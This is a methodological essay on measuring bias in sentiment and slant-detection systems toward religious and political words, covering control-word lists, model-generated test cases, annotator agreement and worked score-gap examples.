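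The solution is to keep the label, here "militants", fixed and change the movement. "The police arrested two Basque militants" and "The police arrested two Corsican militants" express the same attitude, so a system should give them the same score. The linguist can test rival labels separately to measure how much each one affects the system's score, without assuming that a difference in scores is an error.

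### Variants and equivalents

A list should also include other forms of each word, such as "Koran" for "Quran", "Moslem" for "Muslim", and plurals. Lohia's list gives the names of religious groups only in the plural, so a program that looked for exact matches would find "muslims" but miss "Muslim". A program that accepts matches inside longer words would make the opposite error, such as finding "sect" in "insect".

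Translation raises further questions of meaning. In one of Sayeedi and colleagues' examples, a Russian sentence describes a riverbank building that fishermen use as a landmark. The human reference translation has "church", but a language model wrote "temple", which human annotators marked as religious bias. The Russian word *khram* can mean either, so the ambiguity of the original may have caused the mistake. In another example, a model translating from Kazakh wrote "Jesus" where the reference had "Christ". The annotators objected because "Christ" expresses a belief about who Jesus was. A second language model, used to judge the translation, did not flag it as biased.

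The keyword program caught both cases, but it also raised many false alarms. It compared each translation with the reference and flagged it if their overall meanings differed enough and a listed word, or the name of a person, place or group, appeared in only one of them. People checked 1,439 translations, of which the program had flagged 1,145. They found bias in only 313 of the flagged translations, so the other 832 were false alarms. The word lists did not cause all of these, but the result shows that a sensitive word appearing or disappearing is, alone, poor evidence of bias.

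Translating an English list also misses distinctions that English doesn't make. In Bengali, for example, the word a family uses for a relative can indicate whether the family is Hindu or Muslim. To find such words, a linguist has to start from the language itself.

### Control words and the rest of the sentence

A control word shows what score a sentence would get without the sensitive word. Some of Lohia's replacements, which were not designed as controls, would be useless for this. "God", "lord", "allah" and "prophet" all become "devil", and "holy" becomes "unholy". A system should give different scores to "She trusts in Allah" and "She trusts in the devil".

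Lohia's other replacements compare one religion with another, as when "church" becomes "mosque". This can reveal unequal treatment but not which word has the wrong score. If "church" scores 0.2 and "mosque" scores 0, the score for "church" may be too high or the score for "mosque" too low. A control such as "library" helps to show which. If "library" also scores 0, the score for "church" is probably the wrong one.

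A control word has to match the sensitive word in frequency, grammar and the kind of thing it names, and the kind is the hardest to match. "Library" can be a control for "mosque" because both are public buildings, but there is no close uncontested equivalent for the name of a religion.

Some potential controls for political words already exist. Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026), in *MABPD*, built a system that looks for slanted language in news articles. They gave it a list of 234 neutral terms, such as "interest rate", "vaccination" and "polling day", because language models tend to flag these as slanted just for appearing in articles about contested topics. "Polling day" could serve as a control for a political event, though "vaccination" is too contested in many countries to be a good control.

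The rest of the sentence can carry prejudice too. To find words describing the person in their Korean sentences, Cho and colleagues started from a sentiment dictionary with 14,843 entries. They removed words about looks, wealth, sexual orientation, disability, education and occupation, even if the dictionary scored them as positive or negative. All three native speakers then had to agree on each remaining word. With only root forms kept, the final list had 124 positive entries, such as "kind" and "good in manner", and 200 negative ones.

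These words work well in test sentences about religion or politics. If a system gives "The imam is poor" a low score, it could be reacting to "imam", to "poor" or to the combination. The cause of a low score for "The imam is kind" would be clearer. However, the purged list can't be used to test whether a system treats "poor" or "homosexual" as an insult. That would need a separate list containing the words that Cho and colleagues removed.

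### Records of who decided

Joshi and colleagues also made a list of 451 slanted English terms from American politics and news, and documented it unusually well. They wrote the entries themselves and scored each one, from around 0.60 for mildly slanted to 0.90 or more for very strongly slanted. They also explained some of the low scores. "Alleged", for instance, gets only 0.40 because it is usually a neutral legal term.

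They had no independent raters, so they report no inter-annotator agreement. They point out that agreement on slanted words tends to be low anyway. In earlier work they cite, it was 0.144 for crowd workers and 0.419 for experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Instead, they tested how much their scores mattered. Their program picks the highest-scoring listed term in each sentence as evidence of slant. They ran it on 1,173 texts that contained at least one of the terms. Reducing the 19 different score values to eight left 99.7% of the program's choices unchanged, and reducing them to four left 96.7% unchanged. With no scores, 90.7% of the choices stayed the same. Anyone who makes a scored list could easily run this test. It suggests that disputes over whether a term deserves 0.7 or 0.8 hardly matter here, but it doesn't show whether the list contains the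 right terms.

Joshi and colleagues disclose that the program uses 793 terms, of which 342 appear only in its source code. Someone who downloaded the published list would be testing with little more than half of the terms. A good record of a list therefore includes its exact version, the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them, and whether one person or several approved each entry.

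### Test cases written by language models

BTC-SAM, a system by Kardkovács and colleagues, automates much of this work. The user enters a type of bias, such as religion, and the groups to compare, such as Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Sikh. A language model suggests things people stereotypically associate with each group, writes sentences about those associations, and rewrites each sentence for the other groups. It then produces more versions with different wording, grammar or topics.

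The researchers tested 14 sentiment classifiers with the results and with three earlier test sets. The Equity Evaluation Corpus fills 11 handwritten sentence patterns with different names and words. Crowd workers wrote CrowS-Pairs, and ChatGPT wrote BiasTestGPT from word pairs that people supplied. The figures for BTC-SAM are for the version written by GPT-3.5:

| | Equity Evaluation Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | BiasTestGPT | BTC-SAM |
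|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 4,320 | 1,507 | 8,382 | 5,898 |
| Different words | 135 | 2,971 | 4,077 | 5,693 |
| Words per sentence | 7 | 15 | 18 | 22 |
| Failures, religion | – | 12.2% | – | 17.0% |
| Failures, nationality | – | 11.2% | – | 14.4% |
| Failures, race | 7.2% | 12.9% | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| Failures, gender | 4.7% | 13.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% |

BTC-SAM has the largest vocabulary, and the variety helped reveal more bias. On average, about 118 of its original test cases revealed bias in a given classifier. Rewording them revealed bias in another 51 cases, and changing their grammar revealed it in another eight. For example, some classifiers gave similar scores to the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence that called a person extremely competitive, but different scores when the sentence said the person wasn't competitive at all.

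BTC-SAM's higher failure rate for religion is less impressive than it looks, because its test cases can have more chances to fail. A case fails if any two of its versions get different labels or clearly different scores. With four religions, a case can have four versions and therefore six pairs that might differ, while a CrowS-Pairs case has only one pair. For gender, where BTC-SAM also compares only two versions, its failure rate is less than half that of CrowS-Pairs.

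Some failures may also reflect bad sentences rather than biased classifiers. When the language model adapted a sentence about a Christian Sunday school to refer to Muslims, it wrote about a made-up "Friday school". It had a young Christian train for a basketball tournament, a Jew for the Maccabiah Games and a Muslim for a tournament in kabaddi, a South Asian contact sport. A difference in scores could therefore come from the sport rather than the religion. The model also associated the Muslim observances of Ramadan and Eid with Sikhs.

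Automatic checks removed 1,279 test cases, and two of the researchers removed another 635 by hand. The researchers report a total of 2,248 removed, which is more than the sum of those figures, so it is unclear how many they discarded. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which are now old, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But someone who knows the religions still has to read the sentences, because the invented Friday school sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't.

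### How much the choice of words matters

Antoniak and Mimno tested whether different lists give different results. They took six lists of female words from earlier papers. One began with "woman, girl, she, mother", and another with "lady, nun, heroine, actress". They trained word embeddings on Goodreads book reviews and measured how closely each list was associated with words for unpleasant things. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels. The results varied widely in reviews of history books and biographies, and they also varied in a ready-made model trained on Google News. A researcher could therefore have reached different conclusions about the same reviews depending on which published list they used.

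Some of the lists had obvious faults. A list of Black surnames and its paired list of white surnames both included "Harris" and "Robinson". A list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", which makes a link between women and housework almost inevitable. A list of unpleasant words contained "divorce", "poverty" and "cancer", which name grim subjects rather than express dislike of a group.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) repeated this work and reproduced most of the results. Rozado found that removing a quarter of the words at random barely changed the associations with religions and political camps. This doesn't contradict Antoniak and Mimno's results, because a randomly shortened list still reflects the same author's habits, so the remaining words tend to share whatever was wrong with the original. Antoniak and Mimno compared lists by different authors, which better tests whether someone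 else would have got the same result.

Complete test sentences can be faulty too. In a 2021 critique of fairness test sets, cited by Kardkovács and colleagues, Blodgett and others found problems in CrowS-Pairs. One CrowS-Pairs sentence blames Asian people's driving on the shape of their eyes, and its counterpart makes the same claim about white people. The second sentence is nonsense, so a difference in scores would be weak evidence of prejudice. Blodgett and others also warned that such test sets can measure the prejudices of the people who wrote them. BTC-SAM was partly a response to these problems, but its "Friday school" example has the same kind of fault.

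Handwritten sentence patterns avoid such nonsense, but Kardkovács and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which small changes to the patterns, meant to preserve their meaning, considerably changed the measured bias. The safest course is to have two people make word lists independently, test each list with several sentence patterns, and publish all the results.

### An example in English and German

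The following list has 12 sensitive words, each with a control after the slash. It is an untested illustration. The controls match the sensitive words in grammar and roughly in kind, but a linguist would still have to check their frequency in the texts being studied.

| English | German | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| mosque / library | Moschee / Bibliothek | "Library" may have a pleasant connotation of its own. |
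| church / school | Kirche / Schule | Both words can mean a building or an institution, but news about schools includes shootings. |
| Muslim / Londoner | Muslim / Londoner | A city is not a creed. English "Muslim" can also be an adjective, so the sentences must use it as a noun. |
| atheist / pianist | Atheist / Pianist | The grammar matches in both languages, but people tend to admire pianists. |
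| imam / librarian | Imam / Bibliothekar | "Priest" is closer in kind but is itself a sensitive word. |
| headscarf / raincoat | Kopftuch / Halstuch (neckerchief) | "Hijab" is more specific, but German debates are usually about the "Kopftuch". |
| conservatives / employees | Konservative / Angestellte | The plural noun avoids the sense of "cautious", as in "a conservative estimate". |
| liberals / adults | Linksliberale / Erwachsene | German "Liberale" often means supporters of free markets. "Linksliberale" is closer to the American sense but rarer. |
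| refugee / trainee | Flüchtling / Lehrling (apprentice) | Hardship is part of the meaning. Some Germans find the ending "-ling" belittling and prefer "Geflüchtete". |
| freedom fighter / firefighter | Freiheitskämpfer / Feuerwehrmann | Both words usually suggest courage, but only one names a job. "Feuerwehrmann" refers to a man. |
| militant / soldier | Kämpfer (fighter) / Soldat | German uses "militant" mainly as an adjective. "Kämpfer" is less disapproving. |
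| terrorist / arsonist | Terrorist / Brandstifter | Both words name violent criminals, but "Brandstifter" can also mean a political agitator. |

The controls in the two languages are not always translations of each other, because each has to fit its own language. In English, "museum" would work as well as "library" as a control for "mosque". In German, "Bibliothek" is the better match because it is feminine, like "Moschee", so "Die Moschee öffnet um zwölf" and "Die Bibliothek öffnet um zwölf" differ only in the noun. "Museum" is neuter, so the article would also change, from "die" to "das".

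"Employees" replaced "traveller" as the control for "conservatives". In Britain and Ireland, Travellers are also an ethnic group that faces a lot of prejudice, so "traveller" would have been a sensitive word itself. It had looked like a good control because its German equivalent, "Reisende", has the same grammar as "Konservative". The record should explain the change, or the next person to revise the list may put "traveller" back.

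The last four rows need more careful interpretation than the others. "Refugee" may score low because the subject is grim, and the labels for fighters express attitudes that the controls only partly match. A tester could use these words with different nationalities, as with the Basque and Corsican militants, and leave them out of the overall score gap. The "liberals" row is also doubtful because the imperfect translation could cause a difference between the English and German results. The tester should therefore calculate the gap with and without that row before drawing conclusions about the two languages.

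## What a single annotator can and cannot establish

To tell whether a system gives a word the wrong score, a tester needs a reference judgement, which is a person's judgement of what the score should be. In a single-annotator check, one person makes all the reference judgements. Testers often settle for this when money or trained speakers are scarce, and one careful expert can find many errors. But when the expert and the system disagree about a word like "mosque" or "militant", the disagreement doesn't show which of them is biased.

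### What one careful expert can do

One annotator is enough to establish an error that is not a matter of opinion. For example, anyone who knows Russian well can correct a word list by pointing out that *khram* means both "church" and "temple". A local reader can also catch remarks that a stranger would misread. For *POLAR*, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) collected about 110,000 online texts in 22 languages and had people label whether each was polarised, meaning that it set social or political groups against each other. In one text, the writer mentions getting a tan in Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and not having to wait in line at the hospital. All three annotators recognised this as a remark about the privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy.

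An expert can also apply the same rule to every item. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives such a rule for tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. A factual statement about a negative event counts as neutral, and only openly evaluative language makes a tweet negative. Several annotators may interpret this rule differently, while one annotator may interpret it wrongly but is more likely to apply it the same way to a tweet about a mosque as to one about a library.

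The other advantage of using a single annotator is that it saves time. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) had three annotators label how directly Romanian presidents answered 3,574 questions, at an average of 69 seconds per answer. Only one annotator labelled each of the 3,278 answers meant for training a classifier, while all three labelled the 296 meant for testing it. Each annotator therefore worked for about 27 hours, compared with about 68 if all three had labelled everything. This division is sensible because a few wrong labels do less damage in training data than in the data used to test a system.

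A lexicon for Igbo, one of the main languages of Nigeria, shows both the value and the risk of relying on a few speakers. Ogbuju and Onyesolu (2020), in *Development of a General Purpose Sentiment Lexicon for Igbo Language*, ran an English sentiment lexicon through Google Translate, and native speakers then translated the 968 words that the program could not. But the lexicon also contains about 200 words from an Igbo Bible, with sentiment ratings "intuitively determined by the native translators". A Bible has many words for sin, sacrifice and other gods, and a Christian translator may well rate the word for an idol differently from someone who practises a traditional Igbo religion.

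The test of the lexicon could not have revealed such a problem. Ogbuju and Onyesolu used the lexicon to label eight collections of BBC Igbo news as positive or negative overall, and compared the results with those from two English lexicons. All three lexicons agreed on seven collections, and the Igbo one differed from the other two on the eighth. Ogbuju and Onyesolu counted the eighth as 66% agreement, which brought their average to 95.75%. But most of the Igbo lexicon is a translation of one of the two English ones, so agreement was to be expected. Eight overall labels also provide very little evidence about 200 words in a list of 7,000.

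### A consistent annotator can still be wrong

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes three kinds of reliability, first set out by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Stability means that an annotator gives the same item the same label later, reproducibility means that different annotators give it the same label, and accuracy means that the labels match a known standard. A single annotator can demonstrate stability by labelling some items twice, but cannot demonstrate reproducibility.

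Annotators can each be consistent over time and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, and no second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

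A single annotator may also score the same text differently the second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their new scores had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones. The texts included some on which annotators had differed widely the first time, so ordinary texts would probably give higher correlations. The two annotators' new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores, which suggests that their understanding of the task had shifted in the same direction.

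### Why the annotator's bias stays hidden

Suppose each word has a true sentiment value. The annotator's label differs from it because of bias, which pushes the labels for a group of words in one direction, and noise, which is as likely to raise a label as to lower it.

label = true value + annotator's bias + noise

The system's score differs from the true value because of the system's own bias:

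system's score = true value + system's bias

The tester sees only the score and the label. Subtracting the label from the score removes the true value:

measured error = system's bias − annotator's bias + noise

(Strictly, the noise should now have a minus sign, but this makes no difference because it can go either way.) In the following invented cases, the true value of "mosque" is 0 and there is no noise:

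| System's score | Annotator's label | Measured error | System's real bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The measured error is the same in the first two cases, although one system is biased and the other is fair. In the third, the system passes because the annotator has the same bias.

Having one annotator label more words reduces noise but not bias. If the noise in a single label is typically about 0.5, the noise in an average over 100 words is about 0.05, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of words. A bias against a religion affects all the words for that religion, so it remains in the average. Comparing sensitive words with control words removes the bias of an annotator who rates everything 0.2 too low, but not the bias of one who rates only words about mosques too low.

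More annotators reduce the noise further, and they also reduce the part of the bias that is personal. But people who grew up in the same place, read the same newspapers or belong to the same church may share a bias as well. For an average over k annotators from one community:

average bias = shared bias + average of k personal biases

If personal biases typically differ by about 0.3 from person to person, averaging over 25 people reduces their effect to about 0.06. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all 25 share, so with a shared bias of −0.2 the average would look precise but still be wrong. If half of the annotators came from another community with a shared bias of +0.1, the combined shared bias would shrink to −0.05. It would stay at −0.2 if the second community also had a bias of −0.2.

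How much this matters depends on which standard defines the right score. Under the neutral standard, a word that only names a group has a true score of 0 by definition, so the tester doesn't need an annotator to score it and can even use such words to measure an annotator's bias. Under the perception standard, an annotator's bias is the difference between their scores and those of speakers in general, so the tester can only detect it by asking other people.

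### What agreement between annotators measures

The usual way to compare annotators is to calculate inter-annotator agreement. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 50 words as negative or neutral:

| | B: negative | B: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: negative | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A: neutral | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

A and B agree on 20 + 15 = 35 words, or 70%. Some of this agreement would occur even if they labelled at random. A labels 50% of the words negative and B labels 60% negative, so by chance both would choose "negative" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the words and "neutral" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 50%.

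Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A tester who had asked only annotator A would have reported that 50% of the words are negative, while one who had asked only B would have reported 60%. A system that labels 60% of them negative would look too negative by A's labels and just right by B's, and neither tester would know that the other result was possible.

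Real differences between annotators can be much larger. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round of labelling. The experienced annotators found stigma in 30.0% and 24.7% of the items, and the new one found it in 66.7%. A study with only the new annotator would have reported more than twice as much stigma as a study with only one of the others. The first two annotators had already worked together and may have learned to overlook the same things, so the majority isn't necessarily right.

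Kappa can be low even when two annotators agree on most words. Suppose that two other annotators both call 34 of the 50 words neutral, agree on only one negative word, and disagree on the other 15. They also agree on 70% of the words, but chance agreement is about 72% because both say "neutral" so often. Their kappa is about −0.06, slightly worse than chance. This situation is likely in tests of religious and political names, most of which should be neutral. Randolph's version of kappa assumes that random annotators would use every label equally often, and it gives 0.40 for both pairs. Kappas from different formulas are therefore hard to compare, and a report should include the full table of labels.

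A high kappa can't rule out a shared bias. Ștefan and Nisioi's three annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 when judging whether a president's answer was clear, ambivalent or an open refusal. All three were Romanian women aged 22 to 24 with undergraduate training in psychology, and they attended three sessions with an expert to resolve disagreements. Their agreement is good evidence that they had learned the categories, but it can't show whether older Romanians, or supporters of a particular president, would have found the same answers evasive.

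Using a language model as the second annotator doesn't necessarily solve this. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how human experts and language models judged the political leaning of news articles. Sentiment towards Democratic figures shifted the judgments of all of them to the left, and sentiment towards Donald Trump and the Republican Party shifted them to the right. The paper attributes this to shared assumptions about which topics are partisan. Those assumptions may be reasonable, because praise for a party often does indicate a leaning, but a model that shares the human annotator's assumptions can't provide an independent check on them.

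### One reviewer and 50 labels

Parry-Jones (2026), in *Does Welsh Media Need a Review?*, studied how the news site Nation.Cymru wrote about political parties before the 2026 Welsh election. A trained classifier first flagged passages with loaded language. A prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then decided whether the language was aimed at the party in question and gave it a score of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The results for news articles differed sharply between the right-wing party Reform UK and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru:

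| | Reform UK | Plaid Cymru |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 7,237 | 8,346 |
| Loaded language aimed at the party | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| Average score of that language | −0.735 | −0.211 |

The study is about the news site's attitude, but a prejudice in the model could produce the same gap. To check the model, Parry-Jones reviewed a random sample of 50 of its decisions and agreed with 46 (92%). This result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 81% to 97% (95% interval).

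Even at the low end of that range, errors of the kind that Parry-Jones could recognise are unlikely to account for the whole gap. If 19% of the model's scores were wrong by a full point, always against Reform UK or in favour of Plaid Cymru, that would explain 0.38 of the 0.52 gap, or nearly three quarters.

However, the interval covers only sampling error, the uncertainty from checking 50 decisions instead of all of them. If the model's decisions reflect the same view of Reform UK as the reviewer's, the two will agree on passages that another reader would score differently, and reviewing 5,000 decisions would only make the interval narrower. Nothing suggests that Parry-Jones was unfair, but the earlier studies cited in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) found that people who code political texts often let their prior beliefs about the parties influence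 their decisions. The check didn't cover the first classifier, and it found only four disagreements, too few to show whether the model made more mistakes about one party than the other.

Parry-Jones appears to have judged the model's answers after seeing them, which tends to increase agreement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where 410 crowd workers chose labels for excerpts from conversations, mostly about vaccination and community life during the pandemic in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups first saw labels suggested by a language model, and others did not.

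Among workers who saw no suggestions, the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40%. Among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions, it was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The model's measured accuracy therefore rose, even though the model had not changed. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those from workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. The number of excerpts given one label, for people who based their decision about vaccination on data, rose from 4 to 19.

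Workers who saw the suggestions showed no obvious sign of carelessness. They spent no less time on the task than the others, failed about as many test questions, and were more confident in their answers. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts may resist suggestions better than crowd workers do, so subtracting a fixed amount from Parry-Jones's 92% would be wrong. But the figure doesn't show how much agreement an independent reader would have reached.

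Parry-Jones could have tested the model for bias without relying on anyone's opinion of the parties by swapping the party names in each passage and scoring it again. Some passages would stop making sense, but a consistent change in the scores of the others would come from the model, because only the names would have changed.

### How much annotators differ, and why

If speakers of a language nearly always agreed, one annotator would be enough. The agreement figures in *POLAR* show how far this is from being true:

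| Language | Agreement | Texts labelled polarised |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.10 | 48% |
| Burmese | 0.13 | 58% |
| Arabic | 0.25 | 45% |
| English | 0.39 | 37% |
| Swahili | 0.56 | 50% |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 50% |
| Persian | 0.78 | 74% |
| Khmer | 0.83 | 91% |

About half of the German texts are labelled polarised, so a figure of 0.10 means that two annotators would agree on only about 55% of the texts, compared with about 50% if they guessed. A single German annotator's labels would therefore be almost useless as a reference. In Khmer, two annotators would agree on about 97% of the texts.

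These figures don't show that Germans are worse at the task or more divided than Cambodians. The texts came from different websites and concerned different events. For some languages Naseem and colleagues hired crowd workers, and for others they trained native speakers with university degrees. The formulas for agreement differed too, and for Urdu the paper gives a kappa of 0.29 by one formula and 0.70 by another. The crowd workers also had to reach a kappa of at least 0.8 to take part in the main task. This keeps out careless workers, but it may also keep out those with unusual views of a conflict.

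Sentiment labels also vary between annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) covers tweets in 12 languages spoken in Africa. Three people labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. All three gave the same label to 66% of the tweets in Tigrinya but to only 38% in Kinyarwanda.

Belay and colleagues examined whether annotators fall into groups with different views. They calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the tweets both had labelled, then used a program to cluster annotators who agreed with one another. In Nigerian Pidgin, this divided 11 annotators into clusters of three, three and five. The researchers trained models to predict each cluster's labels separately and combined the predictions by majority vote. They compared this with a model trained on the majority label of all annotators.

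The best cluster method scored 71.8 out of 100 in Nigerian Pidgin, against 23.5 for the ordinary model, and 66.3 against 26.5 in Mozambican Portuguese. A program that called every tweet negative would have scored about 23.7 in Nigerian Pidgin, and one that called every tweet neutral would have scored about 26.5 in Mozambican Portuguese, so the ordinary models had apparently learned to give the same answer every time. Beating them is weak evidence that the clusters captured real differences in perspective.

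Belay and colleagues also fixed the number of clusters at three in advance, so the program would have divided the annotators into three even if there were no real groups among them. They knew the annotators only by number, so they couldn't check whether a cluster corresponded to a religion, a region or a habit of choosing "neutral". The method is still useful for spotting possible groups in existing data, as long as someone then finds out what the members have in common.

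Evidence is mixed on whether age, gender or religion explains the differences between annotators. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed more than 200,000 ratings of offensive, toxic or hateful English texts. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but traits mattered in combination with each other or with particular words. In one dataset, hateful words influenced the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In another, age made more difference among strong liberals and strong conservatives than among moderates.

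In one dataset, the number of nationalities, religions and political groups that a text named also helped to predict how offensive people found it. Many of the texts that named several groups were about Israel and the Palestinians, or attacked Jews or Muslims. Maurer and colleagues warn that a model could learn from such ratings to treat the names themselves as offensive.

They also found that Hindu annotators seemed to rate texts with many misspellings, slang words and foreign characters as less hateful. This turned out to be a coincidence. More Hindus than usual had happened to receive such texts, and these particular texts may not have been very hateful. With only one Hindu annotator, researchers could easily mistake such a coincidence for a Hindu point of view.

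For a test of sensitive words, these results suggest choosing annotators by their relationship to the words on the list, such as whether they belong to the religion or support the movement, rather than by age and gender alone. But Maurer and colleagues studied offensiveness in whole texts, so religion could affect ratings of single religious words more or less strongly than any effect they found.

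### Disagreement as information and as error

Many researchers now regard disagreement between annotators as information. If half of a country understands a word as "freedom fighter" and the other half understands it as "terrorist", an average rating close to neutral represents neither group's view. Naseem and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect the complexity of a text rather than mistakes, because people need their own political knowledge to interpret sarcasm and hints. On this view, a single annotator's labels represent only one of several valid readings, and the tester should report all of those readings.

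But people also disagree because they are tired, distracted or unsure of the rules. Abdulmumin and colleagues could observe this unusually well because their software recorded the time of every label. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets, and their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Tweet length and labelling speed made almost no difference. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, and agreement dropped most sharply around the end of a university term, when tests and deadlines were increasing.

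What predicted agreement best was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time were in a similar state of mind and interpreted borderline cases in the same way. They therefore recommend labelling each batch within a short period. Another possible explanation is that the students discussed their labels. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but three people who label hundreds of tweets within the same minute are probably sitting together and could have talked. An agreement of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for a task with so many borderline cases. If the students did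 talk, 0.65 is closer than 0.98 to the agreement that independent annotators would reach.

The most common disagreement was between "negative" and "neutral", with 1,448 cases, compared with 420 between "positive" and "neutral". Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity, because Setswana speakers often criticise politicians indirectly. That is plausible, but these disagreements also became more frequent in the later batches, so some were probably due to fatigue. An annotator working alone would have been just as likely to tire, but nobody would have noticed without other labels to compare.

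Repeat labelling can help to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose A and B from the earlier example label the 50 words again after a month, and each changes 5 labels. Two people with identical views who changed their labels this often would disagree on about 5 words. A and B disagreed on 15, so about 10 of these probably reflect a lasting difference in how they see the words. If each had changed 15 labels, all 15 disagreements could be noise. The method is less reliable if people remember their earlier answers or repeat the same misunderstanding of the rules.

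Even when a dataset keeps every annotator's labels, a system may represent some people's views poorly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predicted individual people's ratings on 46 English datasets. The algorithms did worse for annotators who often disagreed with others, which may mean that they serve people with unpopular opinions badly. But annotators who answer at random also disagree with others, and their ratings are impossible to predict, so carelessness could explain part of the result. Repeat labels from the same annotators would have shown which of them held a steady minority view.

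### The smallest study that would answer the objections

Six annotators, two from each of three communities, could be enough to test religious words in one language. For a list that covers Islam and Christianity, they might be two each of practising Muslims, practising Christians and people without a religion. For words about a liberation movement, they might be two each of supporters, opponents and people from elsewhere who speak the language. With only one person per community, a tester couldn't tell a personal opinion from a shared one. All six should know the language well, and a linguist should settle the senses and translations of the words beforehand.

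Each annotator would label 50 sensitive words and 50 control words in random order, preferably with each word in a short sentence that makes its meaning clear. They would work separately, without seeing the system's scores or one another's labels, and finish within a few days. Nobody would tell them which words were sensitive, although they would probably guess. A few obvious items such as "disgusting" would reveal anyone who wasn't paying attention. About a month later, each annotator would label 20 of the words again.

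This comes to about 125 labels per person. Even if each label took 69 seconds, as long as the Romanian annotators needed for a whole interview answer, the six annotators would spend less than 15 hours in total. Recruiting them would often be harder than paying them, especially in a small language whose trained speakers all attended the same university.

The tester would then compare the system with each community separately. Suppose the communities' average labels for the religious words are +0.10, 0 and −0.05. If the system's average is −0.30, it is 0.25 to 0.40 lower than all three, so the finding doesn't depend on which community one trusts. If the system's average is −0.05, it looks biased by the first community's labels and fair by the third's, and the tester should report both results. Two people can't represent a whole community, so small differences between the averages would mean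 little. If all three communities shared a prejudice, this comparison would miss it. The tester could still find it with matched sentences, by comparing the system's scores with each other rather than with anyone's labels.

The report should include every individual label, both rounds of labels for the repeated words, and the labels from before any discussion. Readers could then recalculate the results without an annotator they distrust, or add labels from a community that the tester left out. Publishing the annotators' religion or politics next to their labels needs more care, because readers may be able to identify six people from a small language community, and in some countries that could put them in danger. The tester should agree with the annotators in advance on what to publish, and may have to describe their communities only in general terms.

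Some projects will still have only one qualified speaker. That person can correct the translations, choose the word senses and judge whether the two versions of a matched sentence should get the same score. The last judgment is still an opinion, but a narrower one than deciding how positive or negative "mosque" should be. Readers can check it sentence by sentence if the tester publishes the pairs.

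## How a difference in scores is measured

The simplest tests score single words, while stronger tests score sentences containing those words. Subtracting one score from another gives the gap. It is harder to determine whether chance could have produced the gap and how large a gap the test could have missed.

### Words on their own

Suppose a system gives these invented scores to six of the word pairs from the English and German list:

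| Sensitive word | Score | Control word | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosque | −0.3 | library | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| church | 0.2 | school | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Muslim | −0.3 | Londoner | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| atheist | −0.3 | pianist | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| imam | −0.1 | librarian | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| headscarf | −0.1 | raincoat | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The sensitive words average −0.15 and the control words 0.10, so the score gap is −0.25.

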